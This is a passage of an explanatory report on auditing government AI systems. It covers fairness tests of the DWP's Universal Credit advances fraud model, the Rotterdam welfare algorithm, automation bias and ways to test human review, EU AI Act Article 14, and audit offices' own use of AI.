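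Their method can also use an AI model's predictions to choose the cases. A claim with a predicted error of €100 might be ten times as likely to be selected as one with a predicted error of €10. The auditor then corrects for these unequal chances, so a €50 error in a claim that had a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts as €1,000. Good predictions reduce the number of checks needed. The interval is still valid if the predictions are bad, but it is wider.

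This lets an audit office use an agency's risk scores fairly safely, even if it doesn't trust them. But every claim must have some chance of selection, and very small chances can distort the estimate. A €50 error in a claim with a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection would count as €250,000 and could outweigh all the other errors in the sample. The auditor can limit this effect by drawing part of the sample with equal chances for all claims.

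Official statisticians have a similar problem when they use machine learning to predict a value for every person or business in a register. *Audit sampling inference for official survey statistics*, presented at the World Statistics Congress in 2023, considers how to use an audit sample to assess an estimate based on these predictions. For the housing benefit agency, this would mean adding up the model's predicted errors across all 100,000 claims and using a random sample to estimate how far off the total is.

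Audit offices can start without these methods. A few hundred random checks of unflagged claims, analysed with ordinary formulas, would give most agencies their first estimate of what their model misses.

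## How can auditors test whether a system treats groups unfairly?

Auditors can compare how often a system flags people in each group, how often those flags are right, and how often it flags people who have done nothing wrong. These comparisons can give conflicting results, so auditors should decide which harm matters most before they see the results. The DWP, Britain's benefits ministry, has published such a comparison for a fraud-detection model, and auditors can learn from both its results and its gaps.

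### The Universal Credit advances model

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who can't wait for their first payment can ask for an advance of up to the estimated amount of that payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024-25. Since May 2022, a machine learning model has scored requests for the risk of fraud before the department pays. According to the DWP's register entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025), the model was trained on the outcomes of past advances.

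A caseworker reviews each flagged request and approves or refuses it. Caseworkers see no risk score and don't know that the model made the referral. The DWP also mixes in some requests that the model rated as low-risk. A person whose request is refused can ask again, and the refusal doesn't automatically end their claim for Universal Credit.

When a caseworker approves a flagged request, the median delay is one day, whereas the DWP typically pays requests that no fraud control picks out on the same day. But the median doesn't show how long the longest waits are, and the applicants asked for money early because they need it. An auditor should ask for the longest tenth of delays in each group.

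The model's savings are small. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) put them at an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, wrote to a parliamentary committee in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that they were less than £5.0 million over three years. They came from about 7,000 refused requests, which works out to at most about £700 per refusal. Schofield argued that the department's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud, but didn't give the cost of building and running the model.

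Nobody knows what share of the fraud the model catches. The DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances, so it uses wider statistics to estimate that fraud and error in advances cost between £0 and £60 million in 2024-25.

The DWP also reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection. It compares the share of requests flagged as high-risk that caseworkers refused with the share they refused in a control sample, which combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant an unweighted half of each, the ratio could not exceed 2, because the high-risk half alone would give the sample at least half the refusal rate of high-risk requests. A ratio of 2.9 is possible if the DWP drew the same percentage of each kind, so that the sample resembled requests as a whole. An auditor should see the sampling plan before relying on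 the figure.

### Four measures that can conflict

Suppose the fictional housing benefit agency has 10,000 claims from tenants under 50, 400 of them wrong, and 10,000 from tenants aged 50 and over, 200 of them wrong. Its caseworkers can check 400 claims. It could flag 200 claims in each group, or use different thresholds and flag 300 from younger tenants and 100 from older ones.

| | Equal flag rates: under 50 | Equal flag rates: 50 and over | Equal precision: under 50 | Equal precision: 50 and over |
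|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 200 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged claims that are wrong | 80 | 40 | 96 | 32 |
| Flag rate: share of all claims flagged | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Precision: share of flagged claims that are wrong | 40% | 20% | 32% | 32% |
| Recall: share of wrong claims flagged | 20% | 20% | 24% | 16% |
| False flag rate: share of correct claims flagged | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 0.7% |

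A system can look fair on one measure and unfair on another. If the agency flags the same share of each group, a flag on an older tenant is half as likely to be right as a flag on a younger one. If it instead makes flags equally likely to be right for both groups, a younger tenant with a correct claim is three times as likely to be checked as an older tenant with a correct claim.

The conflict follows from a simple identity:

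flag rate × precision = error rate × recall

The share of a group's claims that are both wrong and flagged equals the group's flag rate times its precision, which is the share of flagged claims that are wrong. It also equals the group's error rate times the share of its errors that the agency catches. If two groups have the same flag rate and the same precision, the same share of each group's claims is wrong and flagged. Suppose younger tenants' claims are wrong twice as often as older tenants' claims. The agency would then have to catch twice as large a share of the older tenants' errors.

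Even a perfect model would flag more younger tenants than older ones, because it would flag all 400 wrong claims from the younger group and all 200 from the older group. To flag 300 in each group, the agency would have to ignore 100 claims it knew were wrong and check 100 older tenants whose claims were correct.

Auditors should choose a measure based on what a flag does to people. If a flag delays their rent money, the false flag rate matters most, because it shows the burden on people who did nothing wrong. If checks are quick and the claimant never notices them, precision may matter more. Recall matters most when a check helps the person, such as by finding that the agency has been underpaying them.

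### What the DWP found in July 2025

The DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025. If someone had made several requests, the analysts picked one at random. They compared groups on flag rate and precision, counting a flag as correct if a caseworker refused the request. They did not publish a false flag rate or recall for any group.

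For each measure, they divided a group's rate by that of the largest group, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. They called a difference "notable" if the ratio was below 0.80 or above 1.25. They called a group's results consistent if both ratios differed from 1 in the same direction, reasoning that the model should flag a group more often if a larger share of its flags turn out to be right.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag is correct | The DWP's view |
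|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16-24 | Aged 35-44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25-34 | Aged 35-44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45-54 | Aged 35-44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55-65 | Aged 35-44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35-44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
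| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

The figure of 49 for the oldest group concerns few people, since most people over 65 can't claim Universal Credit and the group made up 0.1% of the data. The result for people aged 55 to 65 matters more. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its flags on them were 58% as likely to be correct.

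The DWP didn't publish how often the model flagged innocent people, but an auditor can partly work it out. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be flagged, and the flags on them were, if anything, slightly less likely to be correct. So they were at least 2.27 times as likely to make a request that the model flagged and a caseworker then approved, even though the table shows nearly equal precision across the groups.

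The DWP's consistency test is also weak. The department counted the results for couples as good because both ratios were below 1. But the model flagged couples almost as often as single claimants, and its flags on couples were only a quarter as likely to be correct. If more than about 21% of the flags on single claimants were correct, the model wrongly flagged couples more often than single claimants. The DWP published only ratios, so nobody outside the department can check this. Auditors should ask for the number of requests, flags and refusals in each group.

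These figures also depend on what people told the department. The DWP points out that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so some of the "older claimants" it refused may have been younger people using a false date of birth. If caseworkers were too ready to refuse claims from one group, the flags on that group would also look more accurate than they were.

### Why the DWP kept the model

The DWP saw "minimal concerns of discrimination" and decided that it was reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model. It gave four reasons: a person always makes the decision, the results for couples and for people who reported an illness were consistent, the typical delay is a day, and the model finds fraud about three times as efficiently as random checks. It considered the alternatives worse, since doing nothing would encourage fraud and asking everyone for full evidence would slow down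 honest claimants. It also promised to retrain the model and repeat the analysis because of the results on age and nationality.

The first reason doesn't address the delay, which a careful caseworker can't undo even by preventing a wrongful refusal, and which falls more heavily on the groups that the model flags too often. The efficiency argument is stronger, but it depends on how much fraud there is to find. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a critic who noted that the department justifies the tool partly by the size of the fraud problem and the tool's effectiveness. Savings of under £2 million a year don't make the model disproportionate, since a one-day delay is a modest harm, but they make large differences between groups harder to justify.

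After the promised retraining, auditors can ask for the same two ratios and the false flag rate for the new version, and check whether the figure of 2.80 for people aged 55 to 65 has fallen.

### The National Audit Office's part

The model grew out of a March 2020 National Audit Office report on fraud in Universal Credit advances. Schofield's letter cites the report's figures of around 100,000 fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth an estimated £100 million to £150 million. After the DWP began using machine learning against this fraud, the auditors raised the risks of doing so in a report on the department's accounts, as UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes.

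In its July 2025 report on the 2024-25 accounts, the National Audit Office announced a separate study of overpayments. The study came out that October, three months after the DWP first published its fairness analysis. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had repeatedly raised concerns about the effects of machine learning on vulnerable claimants and had asked for the results.

The National Audit Office stated its conclusion more plainly than the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had, describing claimants aged 45 and above and non-UK nationals as "over-referred". It also stressed that the DWP had been able to test only one of nine protected characteristics. But it based these findings on the DWP's own published analysis, and it did not call for better fairness tests in any of the six recommendations in its summary. It encouraged the department, which then had four more models in development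 or testing, to keep trying new technology.

The July 2026 report on accounts doesn't discuss the model. Financial auditors have little reason to discuss it, because it saves a few million pounds, while the DWP overpaid £6.7 billion in Universal Credit that year. A system can therefore treat a group badly without involving enough money to matter in a financial audit. However, the National Audit Office is using Universal Credit as a test case for its review of the DWP's controls against fraud and error. The model is one of those controls, so the auditors could ask for its results by group.

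Two later documents provide information on the model. *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which the Public Accounts Committee published in September, concerns an assessment of the model's effectiveness. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October, looked at six examples and concluded that the department has many of the right elements in place but should apply good practice more consistently.

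That month the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what the results were by protected characteristic. In *Social Security Benefits* (2026), his exchange with Greenwood, the government replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. The reply could be accurate even if the advances model is still running, because that model refers requests to caseworkers rather than to fraud investigators. An auditor would do better to ask how many requests the model sent to caseworkers.

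Whether a system treats groups unfairly may soon matter to many more people. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the DWP is testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. The DWP reviewed 1.15 million claims under this programme between August 2022 and March 2025. Auditors could ask the department to compare how the model treats different groups before the launch, while it is still easy to change.

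### How many cases does a comparison need?

An agency can calculate flag rates from its full records, so it needs no sample for them. To compare precision or recall, people have to check individual cases, and auditors need enough of them in each group. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 assumes that the auditor follows two conventions, accepting a 5% risk of reporting a difference when the groups don't differ (5% significance) and wanting an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size (80% power).

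An auditor needs about 680 cases per group to tell an error rate of 10% from one of 15%. Telling 10% from 20% requires only about 200 per group, but telling 10% from 12% requires more than 3,800.

Small groups are hard to test with a simple random sample. If 3% of tenants belong to a minority, the sample would need nearly 23,000 claims to include 680 from that minority. The auditor should instead draw a separate sample of 680 claims from each group.

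Sometimes there aren't enough cases for a reliable test. If the agency flagged only 300 people from the minority, the chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 15% is at most about 68%, however many others the auditor checks. Combining several years helps if the model has stayed the same. Otherwise the auditor should publish the range of differences consistent with the data, because a small sample can easily show "no significant difference" when the real difference is large. The DWP called the precision for non-UK nationals "equivalent" to that for UK nationals based on such a test, but its tables don't give the range.

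In very large datasets, by contrast, almost any difference is statistically significant. The DWP's limits of 0.80 and 1.25 are meant to filter out trivial differences, but a ratio within the limits can still affect many people. If an agency flags 2% of one group and 2.4% of another, the ratio is only 1.2, but if the second group has 500,000 people, 2,000 more of them are flagged than would be at the first group's rate.

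Auditors who run many comparisons will also get false alarms. Testing nine characteristics on two measures requires 18 tests. If these were independent and no real differences existed, there would still be about a 60% chance that at least one looked significant. A result that appears in two separate years is much more convincing than one that appears in a single year.

### When the agency doesn't know who belongs to a group

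The DWP tested only one protected characteristic, age. It had no usable data on the other eight, which include race, sex, disability and religion. Universal Credit claimants can choose to answer questions about equality, but the DWP uses the answers only if at least 70% of people respond, and fewer than 70% of the people its model flagged had done so.

Its caution is justified because missing answers can skew the results. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 tenants and 600 answer a question about disability, of whom 120 say they are disabled. That is 20% of those who answered, but the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 12% to 52%, depending on how many of the other 400 are disabled. People who are committing fraud may be especially likely to skip the question.

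A model may be unfair even if the agency lacks the data to test it. The agency can ask a random sample of claimants which groups they belong to and follow up with those who don't reply. It can also have statisticians link the model's flags to records held elsewhere, such as claims for disability benefits. The statisticians can keep the linked file so that caseworkers never see it. The agency can also estimate ethnicity from surnames or neighbourhoods, but errors in the estimates can hide or distort a real difference between groups.

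The DWP also tested three characteristics that it described as unprotected: nationality, living as a couple and reporting an illness. Including nationality in this list is surprising, because race includes nationality under section 9 of the Equality Act 2010. Comparing UK and non-UK nationals is only a partial test for race, because it doesn't show how the model treats British people from ethnic minorities. But an auditor should ask why an agency has put its largest unexplained difference in a less serious legal category.

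### Proxies

A model can treat groups differently even if group membership is not one of its inputs. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) shows why this matters. The IMA, a British watchdog for the rights of EU citizens and citizens of a few other European countries who have stayed in the UK since Brexit, looked into complaints that the advances model discriminates by nationality. After the DWP showed it unpublished data, the IMA was satisfied that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model, and closed the case in August 2026.

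That shows whether the model uses nationality directly, but it doesn't explain why non-UK nationals were flagged more than twice as often. Some other input is probably correlated with nationality and acts as a proxy for it. At the housing benefit agency, one such proxy could be the number of years a tenant appears in the tax register, because recent immigrants have short records whether or not they are honest.

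To look for proxies, an auditor can first try to predict nationality from the model's inputs alone. If this works well, the inputs contain that information even though none records it directly. The auditor can then remove the suspicious input, retrain the model and compare the results. Suppose that without the years in the tax register, foreign tenants are 1.4 times as likely to be flagged as other tenants, instead of 2.3 times, and the model catches 590 wrong claims instead of 600. The agency would struggle to justify keeping that input to catch ten more wrong claims, but it would have a real argument if the input helped catch 300 more.

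Removing the protected characteristic from the agency's records altogether would make matters worse, because the model could still use the proxies but nobody could measure the effect.

### Rotterdam in 2021

In April 2021, the Rotterdam Court of Audit, which audits the city rather than the Dutch state, published *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology"), a report on the city's use of algorithms, including a model that ranked welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The court warned that some of the data the model used could lead to biased results, and that residents could hardly tell whether an algorithm had picked them out. The city stopped using the model that year.

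Two years later, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained and tested the model, which used more than 300 pieces of information about each person. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise someone's score.

The Rotterdam auditors could raise concerns from the list of inputs, without waiting for results by group. The DWP published results by group but kept the inputs secret. Auditors need the results to measure how large an effect is and the inputs to find its cause. A flag could also have more serious consequences in Rotterdam, where it could lead to an intrusive investigation of somebody's main income, than at the DWP, where a flag on an advance usually means a short delay.

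### Does publishing the results help fraudsters?

The DWP withholds much of the technical information from its register entry under a legal exemption for law enforcement. The National Audit Office accepts that public bodies have to weigh transparency against the risk of helping people to cheat. The risk is real for some details, because a fraudster who knew the inputs and the threshold could adjust a false application until it passed.

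Results by group reveal much less. Someone inventing an identity might conclude from the DWP's tables that it is better to claim to be 40 than 60, but this offers little protection when there are other fraud controls. The DWP evidently judged the risk acceptable, since it published the tables. The department also withheld information on whether the training data were complete and representative, and it is harder to see how a fraudster could use that.

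Outsiders can also sometimes infer limits on figures that an agency keeps secret. The DWP doesn't disclose how many requests its model flags. But a flag rate can't exceed 100%, so if people over 65 were 49 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, the model flagged at most about 2% of the younger group's requests.

When details must stay secret, an audit office can examine them in confidence and publish its conclusion, as the IMA did. The public then has to trust the office's judgement, so the office should at least state which measures it compared, how many cases it had in each group, and which groups it could not test.

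## How can auditors tell whether human review works?

Auditors can measure how many of a model's mistakes reviewers correct and how many new ones they add. This matters because agencies often answer concerns about AI by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, which is reassuring only if the official would notice and correct a wrong recommendation.

### When does an official really decide?

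An official needs time to check the case. A caseworker who has to finish 60 files a day has about eight minutes for each. If reading the payslips, lease and tax record properly takes 15 minutes, the caseworker has to accept some of the model's output without checking it.

The official also needs information that didn't come from the model, because someone who reads only a generated summary can't tell that it leaves out a rent increase. Knowing where the model tends to go wrong also helps.

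Human reviewers need the authority to disagree with an AI system in practice as well as in the rules. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) interviewed recruitment and banking professionals. The interviewees generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI system.

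Finally, officials must be able to disagree with the AI system without extra work or penalty, because even a little extra work can deter them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and changing it takes a form and a manager's signature, many officials will accept it. An auditor can count the steps each choice requires and ask whether managers treat frequent overrides as poor performance.

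### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily. It leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. A caseworker makes an error of commission by cutting an award because the model misread a payslip, and an error of omission by overlooking an obvious undeclared job because the model didn't flag it.

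In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps to 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, whose work is close to a benefits caseworker's. Of these, 31 worked alone and 94 saw chatbot suggestions, some deliberately wrong. On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone got 38% right. Those who saw suggestions got 18.5% right when the suggestion was wrong and 73% when it was correct. Even on the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy from 75% to about 30%.

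The caseworkers reported following about 70% of the chatbot's suggestions regardless of its accuracy, and their estimates of that accuracy were almost unrelated to the true figure. But these caseworkers help people apply for benefits rather than decide claims, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. Officials who can consult the rules may do better.

Gaudeul and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system that favoured men and Germans, others from one designed to be fair. The professionals followed both systems equally often, so their review did not prevent the discrimination.

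Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists who saw wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Other research is more encouraging. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, and the evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice about identifying aircraft in 9.0% of trials, but cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9%.

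The best evidence from real public decisions is also positive. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in which child protection workers received a model's risk scores while deciding which reports to investigate. The workers didn't follow the scores mechanically, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Whether officials accept whatever a model recommends depends on the task, the staff and the software, so an auditor can't assume either answer, and someone has to measure it at the agency.

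### What a low override rate shows

The override rate is the share of recommendations that officials change. Suppose the fictional housing benefit agency adds a model that recommends a new award whenever a tenant's circumstances change, which happens 10,000 times a year. A caseworker accepts or changes each recommendation, and the override rate is 2%. If caseworkers never change a correct recommendation, at least three situations fit this figure:

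| Recommendations that are wrong | Share of those that caseworkers correct | Override rate | Decisions still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 3% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 18% |

In all three cases, an agency could present the same 2% as proof that the model is accurate. A fall from 6% to 2% is just as ambiguous, because the model may have improved or the caseworkers may have stopped checking its output.

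A high rate of rejecting AI advice doesn't prove that human review works, because officials also reject correct advice. In a study by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions got just 65% of the hard questions right.

Override rates are more useful for comparing officials. If the agency assigns cases at random and one caseworker changes 8% of recommendations while a colleague changes 0.1%, at least one of them is probably making many mistakes.

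### Queensland's roadside cameras

The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) examined a system with three layers of checks. Roadside cameras photograph drivers, and an image-recognition model looks for phones and unfastened seatbelts. The 2024 figures count assessments rather than photographs, because the model can assess one photograph for both offences.

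| Stage | Who checks | Number | Share that goes further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | The model | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| First human review | Staff of the company that owns and runs the model | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Second human review | Two people at the Queensland Revenue Office | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fine | A court, if the driver contests it | 114,000 | |

The company's reviewers rejected about 95% of what the model sent them, so they were not approving everything. The Revenue Office then decided against a fine in about 23,000 cases, or 17%. These figures are much better evidence of real review than a statement that a person always makes the decision.

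These figures don't show how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong, or how many real offences the reviewers rejected. The 114,000 also includes some fines that the authorities later withdrew. The reviewers never see the 205.7 million assessments that the model filters out.

The first reviewers work for the company whose model they are checking, and the company's contract sets targets for the model's accuracy. The Department of Transport and Main Roads, which runs the programme, checks every week that the model's results agree with human assessments. This doesn't test the reviewers, because if they and the model both mistake a dark object in a driver's hand for a phone, their results will agree and the check will not reveal the error.

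The auditors found that the department had not carried out a full ethical risk assessment of the cameras, although government policy had required one since September 2024. The cameras were older than the policy, but the department had had a year to comply. It also hadn't checked whether its oversight of the programme met the policy, and it had no central list of its AI systems. It agreed to the auditors' recommendations.

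The Queensland Audit Office treated human review as one of the measures for reducing the risks, and told the department to assess whether those measures are complete and effective. The auditors did not themselves measure how often reviewers made mistakes. Auditor-General Rachel Vagg told a parliamentary committee that the audit was about risk assessments and had not looked at the AI systems' code, according to the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025).

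At the same hearing, the committee's chair, James Lister, said that quite a few constituents had complained to him about seatbelt fines. They kept a doctor's letter in the car excusing them from wearing a seatbelt, and police officers had always accepted it. Even a careful reviewer can't see that letter in a photograph. An auditor should ask which facts could change a decision and whether the reviewers can see them.

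### Time spent on each case

The easiest test is to check how long reviewers spend on each case. Even without detailed logs, auditors can calculate the average by dividing the reviewers' paid hours by the number of reviews. At ten seconds each, 2.7 million reviews would take 7,500 hours, about a year's work for four or five full-time staff. If the company had only two reviewers, they would have had about four seconds per review.

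If the software records when an official opens and decides each case, the auditor should look at the fastest decisions rather than the average time. If caseworkers decided a tenth of the claims containing six pages of payslips in under 20 seconds each, they didn't read the payslips in those claims.

A normal review time is weak evidence of careful review, because a file may stay open during lunch and an official can read a document without questioning it. In the food stamp experiment, caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, although the suggestions changed many of their answers.

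### Deciding again without the model

In a blind re-decision, a second official decides a sample of old cases from the original documents, without seeing the model's output or the first official's decision. For example, an auditor might draw 200 cases at random from those in which a caseworker accepted the model's recommendation, and the second official might reach a different result in 24 of them, or 12%.

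The 24 disagreements aren't all errors, because officials disagree with each other even when no model is involved. The auditor can measure how often they do by having two people decide some of the files blind. A panel of experienced staff then determines the right result in the disputed cases. If the panel sides with the second official in six of the 24, about 3% of the accepted recommendations were wrong, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 6%. The test misses any mistake that both officials made.

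An agency can also hide the recommendation in randomly chosen live cases and compare the results. But officials may behave differently during such a trial. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who rely on a risk score more when they see it in more of their cases. If real judges behave this way, a trial that hides half the scores would understate how much they rely on the scores in normal use.

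### Planted errors

The most direct test is to give reviewers recommendations that the auditor knows are wrong. Airports test security screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. To test reviewers of benefit decisions, the auditor needs a copy of the system, so that the planted errors can't affect a tenant's benefits.

Suppose the auditor prepares 1,200 old cases and makes the model's recommendation wrong in 60 of them, or 5%, to match the real model's error rate. If there were many more errors, reviewers would soon become suspicious. The errors should also resemble real ones, such as a weekly rent entered as a monthly one. The auditor should also vary how confident the model appears. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers'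 discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones.

The caseworkers correct 24 of the 60 planted errors, or 40%. In a year, the model makes about 500 wrong recommendations out of 10,000. At this rate caseworkers would correct 200 of them and let 300 through, so about 3% of decisions would still be wrong after review:

5% × (1 − 0.40) = 3%

With only 60 planted errors, the 95% interval for the 40% catch rate runs from about 29% to 53%. The share of decisions still wrong after review could therefore be between about 2.4% and 3.6%, even if the model's error rate is exactly 5%.

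That interval also assumes that all caseworkers are about equally good. If six people took part and each saw ten errors, one may have corrected nine while the other five corrected three each. The total would still be 24, but the share of errors the agency corrects in practice would depend on who handles the cases, and six people are too small a sample to judge the whole staff by.

Reviewers can also add errors by changing correct recommendations, so the test also needs the other 1,140 cases. If caseworkers change 1% of the 9,500 correct recommendations in a year, they add 95 errors, and nearly 4% of decisions are wrong after review. If they change more than about 2.1%, they add more errors than they remove.

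The test takes a lot of time. At five minutes a case, 1,200 cases take 100 hours. People who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual, so the 40% may be too optimistic. The agency should tell staff that such tests happen, but it shouldn't use the results to punish individuals, because staff may then start changing recommendations just to be safe.

### Appeals

Appeal tribunals give auditors an independent view of decisions at no extra cost. Auditors can compare how often tribunals overturn decisions that followed the model and decisions that departed from it. If tribunals overturn 40% of the first kind and 15% of the second, officials who disagree with the model probably have good reasons, and those who follow it may be accepting its output too readily. The officials' recorded reasons can help explain the difference.

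But appeals are a skewed sample of decisions. Tenants who receive too much money don't appeal, and many who receive too little don't know it or give up. In Queensland, a driver may pay a fine rather than take a day off work to contest it in court. A low number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that review works. If a cluster of successful appeals involves the same mistake, though, that strongly suggests reviewers keep missing it, and the auditor can plant it as a realistic error in the next test.

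### Can Article 14 of the EU AI Act be audited?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It will apply to systems like the housing benefit model from December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people who oversee a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Auditors can check most of it:

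| What the overseers must be able to do | How an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations | Ask caseworkers which kinds of case the model gets wrong, and compare their answers with the test results |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Look at the training and at what the software tells users |
| Interpret the output correctly | Show caseworkers ten outputs and ask what each means |
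| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Try it in a copy of the system and count the steps |
| Interrupt the system | Test the stop procedure and find out who may use it |

The duty concerning automation bias is the hardest to audit. A training certificate doesn't prove that a caseworker is aware of the bias, and a caseworker who is aware of it may still miss errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also argues that the act does too little about design and context as causes of the bias because it concentrates on providers. The agency, not the provider of the housing benefit model, sets the target of 60 files a day, and the agency's own duty under Article 26 is to assign competent people.

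The act doesn't set the share of errors reviewers must catch for oversight to count as effective. An auditor who finds that caseworkers correct 40% of planted errors can report the figure and its consequences, but can't say this rate breaches Article 14. The agency could set its own minimum before the test, and the auditor could then judge the results against it.

Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Auditors can check the logs for both verifications, and should look closely at whether they were separate. Two people who each catch 40% of errors independently will catch 64% together, but the second may add very little if they can see that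 the first has already approved the match.

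## What do audit offices use AI for in their own work?

Audit offices use AI mainly to search and sort documents, pick out transactions worth checking, and help with drafting. Most of their tools are small or still in testing, and the offices have published very little about how often these tools are wrong.

The widest recent comparison is *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, a working paper that the OECD published in May 2026. The OECD consulted 15 audit institutions across 14 countries and the EU. It found that experiments are spreading, but that a gap remains between pilots and tools that work on a large scale. Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale* gives the main figures:

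| What the institution has | Share | Number out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| A formal AI strategy | 67% | 10 |
| Internal guidelines or policies on AI | 80% | 12 |
| AI training for staff | 87% | 13 |
| At least one AI tool in production | 87% | 13 |

The last figure doesn't show that offices use AI heavily, because an office counts even if its only AI tool is a small one that reads scanned invoices. The OECD also chose which countries to include, and offices with AI work to show may be more willing to talk about it.

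A survey of chief information officers by EUROSAI's IT working group found much less use of AI. Alvar Nõuakas, who heads the group's secretariat at Estonia's audit office, describes the results in ECA Journal (2026), the magazine of the European Court of Auditors, the EU's audit office. Only 20% of the offices had actively integrated AI into their audit work, and more than half had plans but had not started. This is compatible with the earlier result, since an office can have a working tool that most of its auditors never use.

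### Unusual transactions

An anomaly detection tool works out what is normal in a set of transactions and flags those that differ. Suppose a cleaning company sends the fictional housing benefit agency an invoice of about €2,000 every month. The tool would flag an invoice for €6,000 or a second invoice in the same month. More elaborate tools compare many features at once, such as the amount, the date, the bank account and the official who approved the payment.

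An unusual payment may be proper. The €6,000, for example, might cover extra cleaning after a burst pipe. But the tool will treat a fraudster's false invoices for €2,000 every month as normal, along with any error that is common enough.

Costa Rica's audit office used AI in two audits in 2020 as part of a new approach to public procurement, according to INTOSAI Journal. A more recent Spanish project covered emergency grants after the October 2024 floods in Valencia, which damaged more than 60,000 homes. It combined AI with open geographical data to assess the risk of every grant instead of a sample. In this kind of analysis, an address far from the flooded area is a good reason to check a claim, but a mistake in the map or the address could make a valid claim look suspicious.

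### Reading and sorting documents

GAO publishes a list of its own AI uses. In March 2026 it had ten entries:

| Stage | What the tools do |
|---|---|
| Operational (five) | Search and sort audits of organisations that spend federal grants; group public comments by topic; turn documents into tables; find laws that order GAO to carry out an audit; summarise answers to GAO's staff survey |
| Prototype (three) | Give staff a generative AI assistant; match GAO's work to the interests of members of Congress; look for benefits of GAO's recommendations that the office has not yet claimed |
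| Concept (two) | Find common ideas in interviews and open survey answers; answer IT help desk requests |

All five operational tools mainly process text, and not all of them help with audits. Summarising the staff survey, for example, helps GAO's managers.

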